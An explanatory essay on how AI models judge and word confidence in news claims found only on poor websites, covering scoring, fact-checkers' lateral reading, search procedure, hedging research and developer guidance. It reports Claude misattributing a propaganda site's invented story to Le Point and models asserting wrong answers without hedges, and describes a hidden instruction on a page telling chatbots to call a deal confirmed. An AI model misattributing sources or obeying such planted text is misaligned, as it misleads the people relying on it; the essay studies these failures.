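A test with equal numbers of true and false events can give a poor score to a model that is calibrated in ordinary use. If only 9% of such reports are true outside the test, a model that states 0.09 for every claim is calibrated there, but its Brier score on the test is 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 for always stating 0.5. The testers can correct this by weighting each true event by 0.18 and each false one by 1.82, which restores the 9% rate and lowers the model's score to 0.082.

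With those weights, however, a model that denies everything scores 0.090, which is almost as good. The testers should therefore also report how often the model gave the true event in a pair the higher credence, counting ties as half. A model that denies everything and one that always states 0.09 both get 50%, while a model that can use the evidence on the pages will do better.

A test of whether a model states the right degree of confidence would need to be large. Among 100 independent claims that a model rates at 70%, the share that are true will typically differ from 70% by 4 or 5 points by chance alone. Checking ten confidence levels with that precision takes about 1,000 claims, and more if many come from the same few sites.

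No existing dataset meets all these conditions. Chandak and colleagues' questions come closest in timing and scoring, but the evidence comes from established outlets. ConflictBench has documents on both sides of a claim, some of which researchers altered to be false, but it tests whether a model notices the conflict, not what credence it assigns to the claim. Zhang and Stadie showed models genuine and fabricated articles about events after the cutoff, but asked only whether each article was fake.

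The Twitter rumours that Zubiaga and colleagues collected are the closest in substance to reports on low-quality web pages, but they are more than ten years old, so a current model may remember how they turned out. Repeating that work on content farms would provide recent claims, which Chandak and colleagues' software could turn into thousands of questions. The main expense would be finding out what happened in the cases that no reporter followed up.

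## What should a model do and say when poor pages are all it can find?

A well-calibrated model still has to decide what to look up and how to word its answer. Professional fact-checkers face the same problem when they visit an unfamiliar website, and researchers have compared their habits with those of other educated readers.

### What fact-checkers do

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) observed 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 undergraduates as they judged live websites and searched for information on social and political issues. The historians and students were often misled by features that any site owner can fake, such as an official appearance.

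One task involved the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from the American Academy of Pediatrics over adoption by same-sex couples. MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do* reports that many of the historians judged the two organisations' sites by features like fonts and footnotes, and that some wrongly concluded that the breakaway group was more reputable. Historians are used to scholarly publishing, where several safeguards guard against dishonest citations, but an unfamiliar website has none of these safeguards.

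The fact-checkers used **lateral reading**, which means leaving a page to find out who is behind it. They skimmed the page and then opened other sites in new tabs, while the students and historians tended to read "vertically", staying on the page. According to The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility*, the fact-checkers also chose more carefully which links to open. Digital Promise, an education non-profit, adds that they spent longer than the others on the search results and judged sources most accurately.

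Reading laterally, which means leaving a page to check it against other sources, works only if the searches are good. Stanford News (2017) reports that some historians and students read laterally but searched poorly, for instance by leaving out the quotation marks that make a search engine look for an exact phrase.

This study was small and is a better guide to judging organisations than to judging breaking news. A reader could look up what others had written about the two paediatricians' groups, but would probably find nothing about a content farm that appeared last week. Still, Khan and colleagues' tests of outlet names and addresses showed that models also make the historians' mistake.

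### A search procedure

A model should first trace the takeover claim to its origin. It can follow the links and credits on each of the five pages and search for a distinctive phrase in quotation marks. Content farms reword what they copy, so searching for an odd detail, such as a misspelt name for the law firm, may find more of the copies than searching for a whole sentence.

NewsGuard describes how Claude twice accepted that the magazine Le Point had reported on Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally, an invented story that Meta AI also accepted. Claude cited a site in the Pravda network and apparently never searched Le Point's own site.

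If the model can trace a report only to an unfamiliar site, it should read laterally, checking other sources to find out who owns the site, what else it publishes and who would profit from the story. If it finds nothing, it should treat the publisher as unknown rather than dishonest.

The model should also look for a primary record, meaning a document from someone directly responsible for the matter. For a takeover, that could be an entry in the company register, a stock exchange filing or an announcement by either company. For a mayor's resignation, it could be the council's minutes, and for a ferry route, the operator's timetable. A fresh search is a safer way to find the record than a link on the poor page, because someone who made up the takeover could also have faked the linked announcement. A genuine register entry would settle the question. A missing entry is evidence against the takeover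 only if the register would normally show the change by now.

Without a primary record, the model has to count independent reports. It should group the pages by origin and treat each group as one report, unless a page contains something its author could have learned only by asking someone. A quotation from a named employee might qualify, if the employee exists and other evidence suggests the interview took place. Five copies of one report leave the credence at about 11%, while five independent reports would bring it close to certainty.

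Next, the model should ask which outlets would have reported this deal, in which language and how soon. If it is unsure, it can search for a few confirmed takeovers of similar firms and see whether it finds good reports of those. If it finds none, the lack of good reports about this deal is little evidence that the deal didn't happen.

A model should search further only if a possible result would change its answer. Suppose the companies in a takeover story are large, and the lack of reports from better sources has lowered the model's credence to 2.4%. A sixth copy of the story would raise that to about 2.5%, so the model needn't open it. Announcements on both companies' websites would make the takeover nearly certain, so those sites are worth checking. Once the model has tried the few places that could change its answer, it should stop and report what it found.

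Searches cost money, so commercial pressure favors stopping too early. Columbia Journalism Review notes that a model may also skip the search because it wrongly infers that its training data is sufficient. Training data can't cover events after the cutoff, so a claim about such events always justifies at least one search when the tool is available.

### Putting 2%, 11% and 90% into words

Suppose the model has finished searching for news of a deal between companies and has five pages that all seem to copy one article. If the companies are large, its credence that the deal happened is about 2%. If they are tiny, the lack of coverage by better sources is only weak evidence against the deal, and the credence is about 11%. If a reliable financial newspaper has also reported the deal, the credence is about 90%. The dates in these sample answers are invented.

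| Credence | A suitable answer |
|---|---|
| 2% | Almost certainly not. I'd put the chance at about one in fifty. Five websites report the takeover, but all of them seem to copy one unsigned article from 2 December. The financial press would normally cover a deal this large within a day or two, and I found nothing there on 9 December. A statement from either company would settle it. |
| 11% | Probably not, but I can't rule it out. Five websites report the takeover, apparently all from one unsigned article of 2 December. I'd put the chance at about one in ten. Newspapers often ignore firms this small, so the company register is the place to check. I couldn't search it. |
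| 90% | Very probably. I'd put the chance at about nine in ten. A financial newspaper reported the takeover on 3 December. I haven't found a statement from either company, which would settle it. |

The common wording "Reports say that the company has bought its rival" is accurate whether the chance that the takeover happened is 2%, 11% or 90%, so it doesn't tell the reader which case applies. "I can't confirm the takeover" is nearly as uninformative. "That didn't happen" is too strong at 11%, but at 2% it is defensible for somebody who can accept being wrong about one time in fifty.

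Each sample answer opens with the verdict, because readers may never reach a correction in the sixth paragraph. It then distinguishes what was reported from what happened. By reading the five websites, the model can confirm that they report a takeover, but not that one took place.

A model should also attribute claims only to sources it has read. Claude had read a Pravda site, so it could have said only that this site attributed a report to Le Point. By presenting the report as Le Point's, it gave a propaganda site's claim the authority of a well-known magazine.

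The dates of the article and the search help a reader judge how out of date the answer may be. The article's date shows how long better sources have had to follow it up, and the search date shows when the model looked for their coverage and found none. Somebody who reads the 2% answer a month later can see that a confirmation may have appeared since.

The calculation behind the second answer gives 10.5%, but "about one in ten" is less misleading, because the inputs are rough guesses and a decimal place would suggest that somebody had measured them.

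### How readers understand a hedge

The sample answers could leave out the numbers and rely on "almost certainly not", "probably not" and "very probably", but people read such phrases differently. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) had five people rate how confident sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. These are five of its examples.

| How the sentence was worded | Lowest rating | Highest rating | Average |
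|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannot confirm" | 25 | 45 | 35 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been" | 45 | 65 | 55 |
| "The general consensus is" | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| No hedge at all | 70 | 85 | 78 |
| "I'm positive" | 85 | 95 | 90 |

The five raters gave "I cannot confirm" a score of 35. Developers and cautious writers treat this phrase as neutral, but a reader who took it to mean a 35% chance of the takeover would overestimate the chance more than threefold for the tiny firms and about fifteenfold for the large ones. Five raters are very few, and the sentence they rated was about the date of a performance, so people might read the phrase differently in an answer about a takeover. The ratings are still a good reason to doubt that the phrase withholds judgement. The plain sentence scored only 78, so these raters already discounted a flat statement somewhat.

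How people interpret an expression of uncertainty also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of research on verbal uncertainty, cites experiments in which people took the same expression to mean a higher probability for common events than for rare ones. When researchers held the base rates constant, people also took it to mean a higher probability for events with more severe consequences. "The bank may have failed" would then sound more likely than "the café may have closed", even if the writer thought both were equally likely. Giving a numerical probability alongside the words leaves less room for such differences in interpretation.

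Developers can also train models to choose their hedges more consistently. The method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a 2022 meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite", to match phrases to a model's confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that finetuning with this method improved the calibration of hedges.

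The method's weak point for news is its measure of confidence, which compares each statement in an answer with other answers from the same model. A model with five copies of the takeover story in its input may assert the takeover every time, and the method would then count it as confident. The model would have learned to express its confidence faithfully, but that confidence would still be misplaced.

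### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave. It asks Claude to use good judgement about search results, documents and the output of software tools. Claude may reasonably trust an established programming tool unless it is clearly faulty, but should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites".

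Claude should also treat any instruction inside a search result as information, not as a command. If a page about the takeover contains a hidden instruction for chatbots to report the deal as confirmed, Claude should not follow it and should take it as evidence that the author is trying to manipulate chatbots.

The passage on search results gives no test for recognising an unreliable website and no guidance on how sceptical to be. It warns against trusting poor pages but not against dismissing what they report. The Media Research Center (2026), a conservative campaign group, complained that the constitution barely explains how Claude identifies disinformation or judges a website's reliability. Its criticism is fair on the missing test, although its main concern was free speech and it relied partly on Claude's own answers, which are poor evidence of company policy.

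System prompts could supply the missing detail, but the relevant ones aren't public. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models the company publishes one version, used in some chats with web search off. Chats with search on use other versions, so outsiders can't check what Anthropic tells Claude to do with surprising search results, the situation in which Gemini 3 went wrong.

The published prompts do cover a model that has only its memory. When somebody asks who holds an office, Anthropic tells Claude Opus 5 to give its latest information from before the cutoff, say that it may be outdated and point to web search. Such an answer would have avoided both the denial and the accusation of misinformation in January. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) adds that Claude should say when it can't verify a specific figure, name or fact it states, and admit that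 it doesn't know when it has no real basis for one.

These are good rules for recall, but they give little help when the model has found only five poor pages. It then has a weak basis for its answer and needs to convey how weak. For that case, it would need instructions not to reject a result just because it is surprising, since almost any major news after the cutoff will be. It would also need to know the subjects on which search results are most likely to mislead, such as products whose makers pay to rank highly.

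OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Its first version listed "Express uncertainty" as a default behaviour, and the blogger thezvi reproduced that list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) described defaults on honesty and factuality and introduced tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the document. The core of the Model Spec that month was what OpenAI calls the Chain of Command, which decides whose instructions apply when they conflict but does not help a model decide whether a web page's factual claim is true.

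OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, sets out five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. The company also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, because it thought more capable models need judgement where instructions don't cover a case. How a model handles poor pages therefore depends mostly on its training. Honesty rules out inventing a source, but a model can honestly say "five websites report it" whether or not it believes the report, so a model that only avoids false statements can still leave its reader badly informed.

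On its help site, Anthropic also advises people to review the sources Claude cites and to scrutinise high-stakes advice. Reviewing the sources works well when they are good and the model has summarised them badly. But if Claude has correctly summarised five content farms, a user who follows the links will find that the pages match the summary, and may believe the claim more strongly.

### Would this bury true early reports?

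Looking for better sources may seem to favour institutions. Small outlets sometimes get a story first, and a large newspaper may ignore it for months or never cover it, as with the police stops in Bayruns García's example. If millions of people ask the same few chatbots, and those chatbots give a true report low credence, this could keep the report from spreading. The lack of attention could then look like further evidence against it.

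In *When Claude is Wrong*, Russ Baker makes a related complaint about Claude's description of his news outlet as "conspiracy-adjacent". He argues that readers would wrongly infer that the outlet regularly accepts unsupported claims, such as allegations of election fraud. Baker has an obvious interest in the matter, and his complaint does not show that the description was unfair. But it does point to a real fault in answers of this kind, which is that a label for a publisher does not establish how strong a particular report is as evidence. An outlet with strange views on the Kennedy assassination may still have an accurate copy of a court filing.

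The best reply is that a model following the procedure judges a source by its access and motive, which do not depend on prestige. If the prior is 1%, a takeover report from the tiny trade newsletter, with its likelihood ratio of 100, gives a credence of 50%. If coverage is 0.05, because better sources would rarely report such a deal, their silence lowers this only to 49%. Even if coverage is 0.8, the credence is still 17%, well worth mentioning to somebody who asks. A model that ignored obscure publishers would miss the story in both cases.

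The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Lateral reading depends on what other people have written about a source, so an outlet that institutions dislike will look worse than its record justifies, and a model will find nothing about an outlet that nobody has noticed. Coverage is also hardest to estimate for the people and places that newspapers neglect. When a model has reason to think that better sources would not have covered an event, it can reduce the harm by giving more weight to what the report contains, such as a checkable document.

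A model's wording should also allow for the chance that a doubtful report is true. About one in nine reports that deserve a credence of 11% is true, so "probably not, about one in ten" is a fair description of such a report. Calling it a "hoax" or "disinformation" accuses somebody of inventing the story. A model should use those words only when it has evidence of invention, as with the fake Le Point video, and not just because it lacks good evidence for the claim.

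### Would the answers be all caveats?

The opposite complaint is that a model following these rules would hedge everything, and that people would stop reading the hedges. A badly trained model would do this. If every answer about recent news carries the same warning, the warning is equally probable whether the answer is right or wrong (a likelihood ratio of 1), so readers are right to skip it.

Models today have more trouble with errors they state without a hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Wrong answers were about 2.2 times as likely as right ones to be hedged (24.7% compared with 11.1%), so a hedge was weak evidence of an error. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers were wrong 40.2% of the time. Given one wrong and one right answer, a reader who picked the more heavily hedged one as the error would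 be correct only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites further evidence that models tend to sound sure. One study it summarises found that models prioritised helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. In another, their stated confidence averaged 94% across tasks, regardless of how good their explanations were.

A model should hedge where the evidence is weak and speak plainly where it is strong, which is why the 90% answer about the takeover contains so little qualification. If developers simply made models hedge every answer, readers couldn't use the hedges to tell which answers were more likely to be wrong.

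Specific caveats are also more useful than general ones. Some questions in *Wrong with Confidence* left out whom or what they were about. Models stated an assumption or noted what was missing in only 27 of their 471 attempted answers to these questions. Someone who asks whether "the mayor" has resigned would find "assuming you mean the mayor of Springfield" more useful than a reminder that AI can make mistakes.

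Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 asks the model to keep caveats brief and spend most of the response on the main answer. This is compatible with the advice above as long as the model treats its probability estimate as part of the main answer, such as "probably not, about one in ten" when a user asks whether a takeover happened.

### What is at stake

A supplier is about to send the smaller firm goods worth $1,000, and the five pages report that the firm has just been sold. If the sale is real, the new owner will refuse to pay and the supplier will lose the goods. If there was no sale and the supplier cancels, it will lose $400 in profit. The credence that the sale is real is 11%.

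Cancelling would save 0.11 × $1,000 = $110 on average and cost 0.89 × $400 = $356, so the supplier should not cancel. A phone call to the firm would settle the matter for perhaps $5 and prevent an average loss of $110, so it is clearly worth making. The model should therefore tell the supplier that the sale probably didn't happen and also suggest calling before the goods leave. These are consistent because the costs affect what the supplier should do, but only the evidence affects how confident the model should be that the sale happened.

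In general, acting on a claim pays when its credence p satisfies:

p > cost of acting if it is false / (cost of acting if it is false + cost of not acting if it is true)

For the cancellation, the threshold is 400/1,400, or about 29%. It would be far lower for a parent who reads a content farm's report that a manufacturer has recalled its baby formula, because setting one tin aside for a day is a small inconvenience and contaminated formula can do serious harm. The model should advise that parent to set the tin aside and check the official recall list, even if the report is probably false. Higher stakes also justify more searching before the model answers, much as a higher penalty for errors means it should be more confident before answering at all.

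Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 already applies this idea to children's medicines. If a parent asks for a dose and web search is available, Claude should find the product's label and confirm it against an official copy. If it can't find the label, it should refer the parent to the dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor rather than give a number from memory. A small error can harm an infant and checking the label is easy, so Claude should check even though the number it remembers may well be right. When someone asks whether to make a financial trade, Claude should offer facts and avoid confident recommendations.

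Models sometimes become vaguer when the stakes are high. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. People most need a number in those cases, especially because they tend to take a vague phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome is serious.

Exaggerating the number to be on the safe side is no better. Suppose the model's credence in a sale is 11%, but it tells the supplier 30% because a mistake would be expensive. The supplier will also weigh that expense, so it is counted twice. At 30%, cancelling appears to save $300 and cost $280 on average, so the supplier cancels. At 11%, cancelling loses $246 on average.
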